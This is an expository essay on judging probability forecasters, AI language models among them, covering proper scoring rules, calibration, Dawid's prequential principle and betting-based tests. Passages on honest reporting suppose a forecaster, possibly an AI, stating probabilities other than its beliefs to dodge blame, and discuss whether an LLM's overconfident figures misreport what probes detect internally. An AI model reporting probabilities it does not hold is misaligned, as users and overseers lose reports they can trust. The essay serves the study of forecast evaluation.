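# Judging AI forecasters and honest reporters without assuming a true model

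## What it means to judge a forecaster

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster, either a person or an AI system, assigns to an event before anyone knows whether it will happen. Weather services issue such forecasts every day, and atmospheric scientists developed many of the methods for checking them. Doctors, banks and election analysts use them too, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now state probabilities for central-bank decisions, product launches and wars. To judge a forecaster is to ask what we can learn about its reliability, knowledge and honesty by comparing its forecasts with the outcomes.

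### The sequential protocol

In each round, someone poses a yes-or-no question with a rule for settling it. The forecaster states a probability p that the answer is yes, using whatever information it has at that moment, including the outcomes of all earlier rounds. Once the question is settled, the judge records 1 for yes or 0 for no. After n rounds, the judge has n pairs of forecast and outcome.

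*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of a television forecaster who announces each evening the probability of rain the next day. A forecaster's record can also include different kinds of events, such as rain, an election and a drug trial.

Tests of AI forecasters often depart a little from this order. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) put 287 questions to agents built on eight recent models, all as of 1 July 2026. One question asked whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter, and the official release of 13 August settled it. Because every forecast had the same date, no agent could learn from an early answer before giving a later forecast, as the sequential protocol allows.

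### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been a good one. A single outcome can contradict a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

In May 2011, days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Obama described the earlier evidence of bin Laden's presence as "a 55/45 situation". Since bin Laden was there, an adviser who had said 90% would look better in hindsight, but no one can tell from the outcome whether the intelligence available beforehand justified 90% or 55%.

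The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with the true probability. This is practical for a loaded die, because anyone can throw it a thousand times to estimate the probability. Statistical theory often relies on the same comparison. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2011), for instance, uses loss functions that relate an event's predicted probability to its actual probability. Such work assumes a data-generating law, a probability distribution from which the whole sequence of outcomes is drawn. But nobody can rerun a war, an election or a research project to find out what that law was, or whether there was one.

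To use frequencies in similar cases instead, someone has to decide which cases are similar. Dawid gives the example of the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer could match Sam with other people by age and sex, or also by smoking, diet and exercise, and each choice yields a different death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Adding more detail does not solve it, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) reports a related result that, with finite data, one cannot verify that a forecaster who gives a single definite probability for each case has got every case right.

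Dawid goes further and denies that objective individual risks exist. His practical proposal is to compare the forecasts with the outcomes, without reference to true probabilities. It doesn't depend on his denial, because the judge would never see such risks even if they existed.

Judging a forecaster takes many outcomes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many under generous conditions. They imagined independent elections in which one side always has an 89% chance of winning, and a forecaster who always says 89%. The forecaster would need 28 years of elections to have a better than 95% chance of outperforming a pundit who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against a rival who always says 85%.

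State results add less than one might hope, because a polling error in one state tends to recur in others. If the forecaster's successes in any two of N states have correlation ρ, then after T elections the variance of its measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state. More states shrink only the left-hand term. With ρ = 0.5, fifty states are worth about two independent contests. AI forecasters can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, which eases the shortage, but the same formula applies to them. About half of the 287 questions in the test by Wang and colleagues concerned finance or the economy over the same few months, and one market shock could have moved many of the answers together.

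The standard argument for long records is that the frequency of heads in many tosses of a fair coin will very probably be close to one half. But *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* points out that this "very probably" is itself a probability for a single event, the result of the whole series. A long record makes some outcomes so improbable that people are willing to rule them out, but doing so is still a judgement.

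### Honest, calibrated and informed

People who call a forecaster "good" may mean that it is honest, calibrated or informed. A forecaster is honest if the probability it reports for an event equals its own probability for that event. It is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is informed if its forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not.

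A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, compare a forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days with one who says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, since half of the days given 50% are rainy, but the second forecaster tells the audience nothing about tomorrow. Meteorologists use the long-run average, called the "climatological" forecast, as a reference, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe it as calibrated by construction.

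It is at least as common for a forecaster to be honest but poorly calibrated. For example, an analyst may report 95% for each of a series of claims because that is her actual opinion, but she is overconfident if only 70% of them come true.

Sincerity is harder to define for an AI system than for a person. On the standard account, a person's own probability is the odds at which that person would bet. For language models, researchers instead examine the model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied a forecasting model, EF-8B, whose answers were right 70% of the time when it stated a probability of 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. The researchers also trained a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. The probe's estimates had about half the calibration error of the stated probabilities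 (0.044 against 0.093). *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that in such cases the model contains the information but fails to put it into words, which would make the overconfident figure a misreport.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. A probe trained on right and wrong answers takes its scale from those answers, so it can be calibrated even if nothing in the model corresponds to a belief. The probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the stated ones, but they were no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.756 and the stated probabilities scored 0.758. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) does distinguish agreement between the confidence a model expresses and the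 confidence it holds from agreement with the facts, and uses the name "faithful calibration" only for the first.

An informed forecaster may report probabilities less extreme than its beliefs. For example, a forecaster who is certain it will rain on odd days and stay dry on even days might announce a 75% chance of rain on odd days and 25% on even days, to avoid blame for a confident miss. Its forecasts still separate the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly, but someone who sincerely believed 75% and 25% would leave the same record. In a more extreme case, a forecaster who knows each day's weather in advance says 50% every day. If it rains on half the days, this forecaster is calibrated but dishonest, and its record is the same as that of a forecaster who knows only the average.

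### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. Two rules dominate. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − eᵢ)²,

where eᵢ is 1 if event i happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some works, among them *Calibration in Context* (2026), add up the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question.

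The logarithmic score, which goes back to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, gives a forecast probability p a penalty of −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, raising the forecast from 99% to 99.99% increases the Brier penalty only from 0.98 to just under 1, but doubles the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 9.2. At 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

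Both are proper scoring rules: the expected score is best when the forecaster reports its own probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the forecaster's own probability and q the probability it reports. The penalty it expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a quadratic penalty of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 90% but reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.13 instead of 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, misreporting adds an expected penalty of p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero at q = p and positive everywhere else.

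Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, this falls as q rises, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% does best to announce 100%.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when it reports what it believes. This holds even if its beliefs are badly mistaken, because the expectation uses its own probabilities. The argument for honest reporting also assumes that the forecaster's only goal is a low expected penalty. A forecaster that cares about its reputation, or about how the audience will act on the forecast, may accept a higher penalty. Small changes to a proper rule can also remove the incentive to be honest. Gneiting and Raftery note that "skill scores", which rescale a score against a reference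 forecast, are generally improper even when the original score is proper. Judging forecasters on calibration alone can also give them a reason to misreport.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score mixes calibration with information, and a simple piece of algebra separates them. Put all questions with the same stated probability into one group. For each group, let f be the share of its events that happened. Then

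B = K + R.

The calibration part K is the average of (p − f)², the squared gap between the stated forecast p and the observed frequency f. The refinement part R is the average of f(1 − f), the variation in outcomes within each group. Both averages are taken over questions, so larger groups count for more, and lower is better for both. The score splits this way because of the identity in the propriety proof, with f in place of the forecaster's own probability and p in place of the report.

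Suppose that a forecaster answers ten questions, saying 80% five times and 20% five times.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Contribution to K | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.02 | 0.20 |

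Calculating the score directly gives the same result. Of the ten forecasts of 80% or 20%, seven missed by 0.2 (four at 20% and three at 80%), for a squared error of 0.04 each. The other three missed by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64 each. The total is 2.20, and dividing by ten gives 0.22.

A forecaster who said 40% all ten times would be perfectly calibrated, with K = 0. But the single group has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6, so the Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the first forecaster's score despite that forecaster's calibration error. Foster and Hart conclude that expertise lies in sorting cases, which R measures, and that relabelling the groups can repair K afterwards. In the example, changing every 80% to 60% would lower the first forecaster's score to 0.20.

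Ten answers also prove little. Even if 80% had been exactly right for five independent events, there would have been about a 26% chance that three or fewer happened. A forecaster who never states the same number twice puts every question in its own group, which makes R zero however little the forecaster knows. Analysts therefore pool nearby forecasts, usually into ten ranges, and the equation then holds only approximately.

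Real records show why both parts are needed. In the July test by Wang and colleagues, two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had similar Brier scores of about 0.17 and 0.18, but their average gaps between stated and observed frequencies were 0.058 and 0.110. The researchers also ran 300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, of which 22% resolved Yes. Three models without search tools had Brier scores of roughly 0.15 to 0.17, while a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 0.17. The comparison favors the constant forecast because nobody knew the Yes rate in advance, but it shows how much of a respectable score can come from the base rate.

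"Better informed" does not always have one meaning, either. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the split into calibration and refinement holds for every proper scoring rule. They also construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score. When two forecasters sort cases differently, the choice of rule can therefore decide which counts as the expert.

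A judge who trusts no model of the outcomes has only the record of forecasts and outcomes to work with. Observed frequencies are direct evidence about calibration, but only for questions that already have answers. Refinement is some evidence of the forecaster's knowledge if there is a simpler forecaster to compare with. Honesty depends on the forecaster's own probability, which is never in the record. Which of these three properties can the record establish, and under what assumptions?

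## The prequential principle: judging only forecasts issued and outcomes seen

Statisticians often judge a method by how it would perform if some model of the data were true. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed instead running the method through the sequential protocol and comparing its forecasts with what happened. He called this approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he recalls that his interest in testing probabilities came from regular meetings with doctors at the Royal College of Physicians, where they discussed what a probabilistic prediction means.

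### The weak principle

A forecasting strategy is a rule that gives a forecast for every possible history of outcomes. Only one history occurs, so the forecaster never issues most of the forecasts in its strategy. In *Prequential probability*, Dawid and Vovk (1999) give a weak prequential principle, under which any criterion of agreement between forecasts and outcomes must depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed.

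One reason to judge only the forecasts issued and the outcomes seen is that some forecasters have no strategy to inspect. A weather forecaster may just make up her mind each evening. The betting game in Shafer's (2023) *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* also doesn't require the forecaster to have a plan for what to say next.

A criterion can violate the principle without looking odd. Suppose it rains ten days in a row. Forecaster A says 50% on the first day and 80% on every later day, whatever the weather. Forecaster B also starts at 50%, but then says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Since no day was dry, both issued the same ten forecasts.

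Each strategy also implies a marginal probability for each day, which is the chance of rain on that day as judged before the first day. For A, this is 80% on every day after the first. For B, it is 50% on every day, because on day two it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same sum applies to each later day. It rained every day, so a judge who compares the frequency of rain with the average marginal probability will find a gap of 23 percentage points for A and 50 for B. The gaps differ only because of the forecast B would have given after a dry day, which never occurred.

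Judging a forecaster by marginal probabilities can also make a correct forecaster look wrong. Dawid and Vovk imagine a coin whose bias is a random number between 0 and 1. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 50% for every toss, but the long-run frequency of heads will equal the bias, which could be 90%. Sequential forecasts avoid this problem because each one takes the earlier tosses into account. After r heads in n tosses, someone who knows how the coin was chosen will give heads a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches the bias as n grows.

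The same difficulty arises when an AI system answers many questions at once. The forecasts in the July 2026 test by Wang and colleagues shared a single date and were marginal probabilities. The weak principle lets a judge use them because the agents issued them. But the answers may be correlated, so even if every forecast was right, the judge cannot assume that the frequency of events will settle near the average forecast.

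### The strong principle

A criterion can comply with the weak principle even if it approves every forecaster or none. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) notes that consistency with the principle is not enough to justify the test it proposes. A judge also needs to know how often a test would reject a good forecaster, and this rate normally depends on the distribution that generates the data.

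Dawid and Vovk's strong prequential principle applies when the outcomes follow some law P and the forecaster calculates its forecasts from the same P. It requires a test's statistical behaviour, such as its rate of false alarms, to be the same for every P, at least in long records. Dawid and Vovk also describe a machine that reads each forecast and decides the outcome by tossing a coin with that bias. A forecaster facing this machine is right by construction, so the test should treat it as right whatever probabilities it states.

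Some natural tests fail this requirement. In one of Dawid and Vovk's examples, the outcomes are measurements, and each forecast is a bell curve. One forecaster expects each measurement to be half the one before. Another expects 2 every time after the first. If every measurement turns out to be 4, both issue the same curves, centred on 2. Suppose the judge looks only at the last measurement and calculates the probability, as of the outset, of a value at least that high. This probability is 0.00027 under the first forecaster's law and 0.023 under the other's, about 85 times larger, even though the forecasts issued and the outcomes are the same. If the judge adds up all the measurements instead, the two probabilities converge as the record grows.

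### Calibration, overall and on chosen rounds

The simplest criterion that complies with both principles is overall calibration: the average forecast and the frequency of the event must converge, so that

(1/n) Σ (eᵢ − pᵢ) → 0.

If the forecasts come from the law that governs the outcomes, this happens with probability 1, whatever the law is. But the criterion is very easy to satisfy. Where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who says 0% before every rainy day and 100% before every dry day will pass. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, gives the milder example of a forecaster who says 50% every day when rainy and dry days alternate.

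A stricter test checks calibration on a subsequence, a set of rounds that the judge picks by a rule. The rule may use all earlier forecasts and outcomes and the current round's forecast, but the judge must apply it before the outcome is known. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid suggests picking days that follow two rainy days in a row and have a forecast below 50%. In the example of alternating weather, the judge could pick every day that follows a dry one and would find that it rained on all of them, though the forecaster had said 50% each time.

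The judge must decide whether to include each round before seeing its outcome, since a judge who saw the outcomes first could pick only dry days and make almost any rain forecaster look bad. Dawid (1982) proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must give probability 1 to the average forecast and the observed frequency converging on any infinite subsequence chosen this way. If they fail to converge, the result contradicts the forecaster's own probabilities, so the judge needs no rival model. Ordinary calibration is a special case in which the judge selects the rounds with a forecast close to, say, 30%.

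Other rules reveal faults that ordinary calibration misses. A forecaster that uses the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability of rain will be calibrated in the ordinary sense whenever the frequency of rain approaches a limit. But if rainy days cluster, its forecasts will be too low on days that follow rain.

Dawid found his theorem awkward. It implies that a coherent forecaster "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", and few real forecasters have records that would justify such confidence. It also implies that a forecaster is, strictly speaking, incoherent if it notices that events it gives an 80% chance happen 72% of the time and starts saying 72% instead. This seems to me a reason to doubt that coherence is a complete standard of rationality, rather than a reason not to recalibrate.

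### A test for finite records

Convergence is a property of an infinite record. For a finite one, Dawid and Vovk describe a test that Dawid had developed with Seillier-Moiseiwitsch in 1993. The judge chooses a bound B in advance. After each round, the judge adds p(1 − p) to a running total, this being the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. In the first round where the total reaches B, the judge stops and calculates

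z = Σ (eᵢ − pᵢ) / √B.

If the forecasts are right and B is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose a forecaster says 80% a hundred times, and B is 16. Each forecast adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the total reaches 16 in the hundredth round. If 72 of the events happened, against an expected 80, then z = (72 − 80)/4 = −2. Under the normal curve, the probability of a value at least this far from zero in either direction is 4.6%, just under the conventional 5% threshold. But the normal approximation is rough here. An exact calculation for a hundred independent events at 80% gives 5.9%, so a judge who applied the threshold strictly would no longer reject the forecasts.

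The judge does not have to assume separately that the rounds are independent. A forecaster who says 80% in every round, having seen all the earlier outcomes, has already claimed that those outcomes do not change the probability. Forecasts all issued on a single date do not imply this, because the forecaster had not yet seen any of the outcomes.

Stopping at a set total variance, rather than after a fixed number of rounds, keeps the scale of the test the same for every forecaster. Someone who always says 99% adds only 0.0099 to the variance per round and needs 1,617 rounds to reach 16. Someone who says only 0% or 100% never reaches it, but a single miss refutes them. The judge must also keep to the chosen B, because checking z after every round and stopping when it looks bad would raise the rate of false alarms. Tests based on betting avoid this problem.

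Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the overall test can miss an overconfident forecaster. Suppose the same forecaster also says 20% a hundred times, and 28 of those events happen. Over all 200 rounds, the expected and actual totals are both 100, so z is 0. Splitting the record by stated probability gives z = −2 for the 80% forecasts and z = 2 for the 20% forecasts. Dawid and Vovk allow the judge to treat values from separate subsequences as independent and add their squares. The sum here is 8, and the probability of a sum at least that large is about 1.8% if the forecasts are right.

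### When two forecasters both pass

*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that if two forecasters issue computable forecasts of the same outcomes, and both are calibrated on every subsequence that a computer program could pick out, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero. Passing all these tests is therefore meaningful, because forecasters with very different opinions cannot all do it in the long run.

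If A's forecast exceeds B's by at least ten percentage points in infinitely many rounds, the judge can select exactly those rounds, because both forecasts are available before the outcome. A's average forecast on them is at least ten points higher than B's. The frequency of the event cannot converge to both averages, so at least one forecaster fails.

Dawid took the shared forecasts to be a kind of objective probability that does not require the same event to be repeated. But these probabilities depend on the information that the forecasters and the judge may use. A forecaster with radar and one with only past rainfall can each be calibrated relative to what they know, and the theorem does not require them to agree.

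The theorem also guarantees nothing about a finite record. Suppose A says 80% and B says 60% on each of twenty questions, and fourteen of the events happen. A expected sixteen and B expected twelve, so their z values are about −1.1 and 0.9. Neither forecaster is close to being rejected, although they disagree by twenty percentage points on every question. The theorem does not supply the forecasts on which everyone would agree, either. Dawid (2004) reports that no computable procedure can find them from the data, and that for some sequences of outcomes no forecaster passes all the tests.

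That article treats a theory as refuted when an event to which it gives probability 1 fails to occur. When asked in the 2023 conversation whether this was practical, Dawid called it "completely unachievable". For real records, the judge has to use events of high probability instead and accept some false alarms.

### Comparing forecasters by likelihood and code length

Calibration tests assess one forecaster at a time. To compare several, the judge can add up each forecaster's logarithmic penalties. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so each total is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. In the example of ten rainy days, forecaster A gave the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.8⁹, or about 6.7%. Forecaster B gave it the same probability, so they get the same score, as the weak principle requires.

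A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly data favor one model over another. The usual justification for this measure assumes that one of the models is true. Dawid points out in his slides that the prequential reading does not need this assumption, because on that reading the ratio only shows which forecaster predicted better.

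With logarithms to base 2, the score is also a length in bits. An outcome with a forecast probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth adds 3. If a sender and a receiver both have the forecaster, they can compress the outcomes to about as many bits as the total score by giving shorter codes to outcomes with higher forecast probabilities. The minimum description length method chooses the model that compresses the data best, and *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes Dawid's approach to choosing models as closely related.

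The table scores five sets of forecasts on the hundred events of which 72 happened.

| Forecasts | Total score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 100.0 |
| Always 80% | 88.2 |
| Always 70% | 85.7 |
| Always 72%, chosen in hindsight | 85.5 |
| Learner: (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n rounds | 88.7 |

The forecaster who always says 70% beats the one who always says 80% by 2.5 bits, a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 to 1. The learner starts at 50% because it doesn't know the frequency, and it finishes only half a bit behind the forecaster who always says 80%. Having to learn the frequency left it 3.2 bits behind the best constant forecast, which nobody could have known in advance.

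The prequential approach needs no separate test data, because each outcome tests the learner once and only afterwards becomes training data. If a method overfits, mistaking noise for a pattern, its next forecast will be worse. In the usual procedure, researchers fit a forecasting method to one part of the data and test it on the rest. *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection* (Frazier and Poskitt, 2025) explains that a larger training set improves the fit but leaves fewer outcomes for the test, which makes the evaluation less precise. Cross-validation reduces this problem by using each part in turn as the test set, but it then uses later outcomes to help predict earlier ones.

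The learner has to update after every outcome, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. The total score also includes early mistakes, so a slow learner can score worse even if it has become the better forecaster by the end.

### Asking a copy what it would have said

The weak principle is easy to accept when the forecasters are people, because nobody can go back and find out what a meteorologist would have said on Tuesday if Monday had been dry. With an AI system, a tester can come close to finding out by loading a saved copy, changing Monday's weather in its record and asking again. A copy of forecaster A would answer 80%, and a copy of B would answer 20%. This one query distinguishes two forecasters with identical records, but under the weak principle the judge must disregard it.

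Anyone choosing between A and B would want to know the answer, particularly with a dry season coming. But it can't be scored, because no Tuesday followed a dry Monday. To prefer B, the user has to believe that dry days tend to follow dry days. That may be sensible, but it is a model of how the outcomes arise, which the judge was trying not to assume.

The query is also hard to set up. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen question whether a forecaster who uses outside information has a well-defined answer for every history. To find that answer, someone would have to replace an outcome, wait for the world to produce new information in response, and repeat this for each round, which they compare to "local surgery". If Monday had been dry, the satellite images and the news would also have been different. A tester who changes only the rainfall figure gives the copy inconsistent facts, which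 may affect its answer.

Vovk and Shen also prove a result that supports the principle. A judge can consider every strategy that could have produced the issued forecasts, and reject the record only if the outcomes look abnormal under all of them. Alternatively, the judge can bet against the issued forecasts and ignore strategies altogether. For infinite records and the most powerful tests of each kind, both methods reject the same records. In this idealized setting, a judge who wants to know whether the forecasts fit the outcomes can therefore ignore the rest of the strategy.

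Unissued forecasts have other uses. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that good prequential calibration does not imply that the forecasts come from a single coherent law, and a tester can look for contradictions by asking a copy of the forecaster related questions. Some tests that can expose an ignorant forecaster also use forecasts it never issued. The weak principle is a sound rule for scoring a record, but it is too narrow for deciding which AI system to trust in new conditions. A tester with a copy can often get the extra evidence while still following the principle by asking the copy about more future events, since its answers count as issued forecasts and their outcomes will be seen.

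## Testing a forecaster by betting against it

A stated probability can serve as a price. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, its forecast implies that 0.80 is a fair price, for both buyer and seller, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A tester can challenge the forecaster by trading at its prices with play money, and large gains are evidence that the prices are wrong. A tester who bets may look at the result after every outcome, whereas the z test has to wait until the variance reaches a set total.

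### Skeptic's game

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, set out the test as a game. They call the tester Skeptic, who starts with a capital of 1. Each round has three steps:

1. The forecaster states a probability p.
2. Skeptic buys s tickets at price p. Each ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A negative s means that Skeptic sells tickets, which is a bet against the event.
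3. The outcome y arrives, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Skeptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

Skeptic may use any available information to choose s, including p and all earlier outcomes, but must never risk going into debt. With capital K, Skeptic can therefore buy at most K/p tickets or sell at most K/(1 − p). If the forecast is 90% and the capital is 1, Skeptic can buy at most about 1.11 tickets or sell at most 10. Selling 10 reduces the capital to 0 if the event happens and raises it to 10 if it does not.

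### Why a capital of 20 counts against the forecaster

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that Skeptic's capital has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C if each forecast p is the event's probability given everything Skeptic knew when placing the bet.

To prove this, assume p is right. A ticket is then worth its price on average, so no bet changes Skeptic's expected capital. Suppose Skeptic stops betting once its capital reaches 20, or after n rounds if it hasn't by then. Stopping only means buying no more tickets, so the expected final capital is still 1. Let a be the probability that Skeptic reaches 20 within the n rounds. Those cases contribute at least 20a to the expected capital, and the other cases contribute at least 0, because Skeptic never goes into debt. So 20a is at most 1, which means a is at most 1/20. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the chance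 of ever reaching 20.

Because the 5% limit applies to the chance that capital ever reaches 20, a tester can check after each outcome, stop as soon as it does, and still wrongly reject a good forecaster at most 5% of the time. Ordinary tests lack this protection. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2022) used a standard t-test to compare two equally good forecasters over 600 simulated rounds, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. When they also checked after 150, 300 and 450 rounds and stopped at the first significant result, the rate rose to 12%. However, in the same simulations, the t-test without early stopping was generally better than the betting test at detecting real differences.

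Ville's bound also satisfies the strong prequential principle for records of any length, because the 1/20 limit holds under every law the forecaster might have used. Dawid and Vovk suggest reporting 1 divided by the highest capital so far as a measure of mismatch, to be read like a significance level. If the capital once reached 50 and later fell to 3, this measure is still 0.02.

Statisticians call Skeptic's capital an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true, no matter when one stops. Its value at a given moment is an e-value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a language model's accuracy on test questions rather than its calibration.

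### Every bet is a rival forecast

Suppose that Skeptic believes the event has probability q rather than p, and buys

s = K(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

tickets. Substituting this into s(y − p) shows that the capital is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. The reverse also holds. Any bet that Skeptic can afford corresponds to some q between 0 and 1, namely q = p + s·p(1 − p)/K.

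After many rounds, Skeptic's capital is the product of these ratios, which is the likelihood ratio between a rival forecaster with Skeptic's opinions and the actual forecaster. The logarithm of this capital is the difference between their logarithmic scores. Because the logarithmic score is proper, Skeptic maximizes the expected growth of its log capital by betting according to its real opinion.

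The forecaster said 80% a hundred times, and 72 of the events happened. A Skeptic who bet against those forecasts as if the chance were 70% would have ended with a capital of about 5.7, well short of 20.

Testing a forecaster only by betting loses nothing, because a theorem of Ville's, cited by Vovk and colleagues, turns any conventional test into a betting strategy. Suppose a forecaster will say 90% on each of three questions, and a tester plans to reject it if at least two of the events fail to happen, which has probability 0.028 if the forecasts are right. Skeptic can spend the whole capital on a claim that pays out if the forecaster is rejected, and trade after each answer so that the capital always equals the claim's fair value. The capital rises to 6.8 times its starting value if the first event fails to happen, and to 35.7 times if the second fails too. To price the claim at the start,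 however, Skeptic has to know what the forecaster would say in later rounds. Skeptic does not need to know this if each bet depends only on the current forecast and the past.

### An AI that says 90%

Suppose an AI system gives a 90% chance to each of a long series of events, and 80% of them happen. Skeptic suspects overconfidence and bets as if the chance were 80%. Skeptic's capital is multiplied by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889, each time an event happens, and by 0.2/0.1, or 2, each time one doesn't.

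Because the capital grows by multiplication, its typical growth depends on the mean of the logarithm:

0.8 × ln(0.889) + 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.0444 per question.

Since ln(20) is 2.996, Skeptic needs about 68 questions to reach 20, but luck makes this number vary widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 60. If exactly 80 of the first 100 events happen, Skeptic's capital is 85. If 90 happen, as they would if the AI were right, Skeptic is left with 0.025.

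Skeptic can also lose to a bad forecaster. Suppose Skeptic guesses the wrong direction and bets as if the chance were 95%. The multipliers are 1.056 and 0.5, so if the event happens on 80 of 100 questions, Skeptic's capital ends at about 0.00007. Skeptic also loses money over time if it guesses the right direction but bets as if the chance were 60%, because that opinion is further from the truth than the AI's forecast. In this example, Skeptic loses by betting as if the chance were anything below about two thirds.

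The remedy, used by Vovk and colleagues, is to split the capital evenly before the first bet, with one account for betting on the events and another for betting against them. If Skeptic bets one half as if the chance were 80% and the other as if it were 95%, the total after the same hundred questions is 42. The second account is almost worthless, but splitting the capital only halves Skeptic's possible winnings. Since the first account now has to reach 40, the test takes about 16 more questions.

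A Skeptic who doesn't know the true frequency can spread the capital evenly over all rival opinions from 0% to 100%. The combined bets match those of the learner who forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n rounds. Against the AI that forecasts 90%, this Skeptic has a capital of 8.5 after 100 questions and needs about 120 questions to reach a capital of 20.

Dividing the capital also makes the tester account for failed attempts. If twenty testers each start with 1 and only the winner reports, the chance that at least one of them reaches 20 against a perfect forecaster may be far above 5%. If they share a single unit of capital instead, Ville's bound still limits the chance that their total ever reaches 20 to 5%.

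### Sequential tests for forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts give a probability distribution over the possible values of a number, such as next year's inflation rate. The usual way to check them is to find each outcome's position in its forecast, which is the probability the forecast gave to that value or lower. If a forecast gave a 30% chance to inflation of 2% or less, and inflation was exactly 2%, the position is 0.3. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly over positions from 0 to 1. If too many fall near 0 and 1, the forecasts were too narrow, and if too many fall in the middle, they were too wide.

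Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, in *Sequentially Valid Tests for Forecast Calibration*, turned this check into a betting game. For forecasts made one step ahead, the null hypothesis is that the next position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier positions were. Skeptic bets by naming another distribution of positions. The bet multiplies Skeptic's capital by that distribution's density at the observed position, divided by the uniform density, which is 1 everywhere.

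Skeptic can bet without knowing the forecaster's fault in advance. Before each round, Skeptic fits a beta distribution to the positions seen so far and uses it for the next bet. A sloped beta density corresponds to bias, a hump to forecasts that are too wide, and a U shape to forecasts that are too narrow. Arnold and colleagues place no bets for the first ten rounds, because the fit would be unstable.

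Their null hypothesis is weaker than the claim that each forecast is right. They describe a forecaster who knows the correct bell curve but always averages it with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Every forecast is wrong, yet the outcomes' positions within the forecast distributions are uniform and independent, so no bet based on past positions can be expected to gain.

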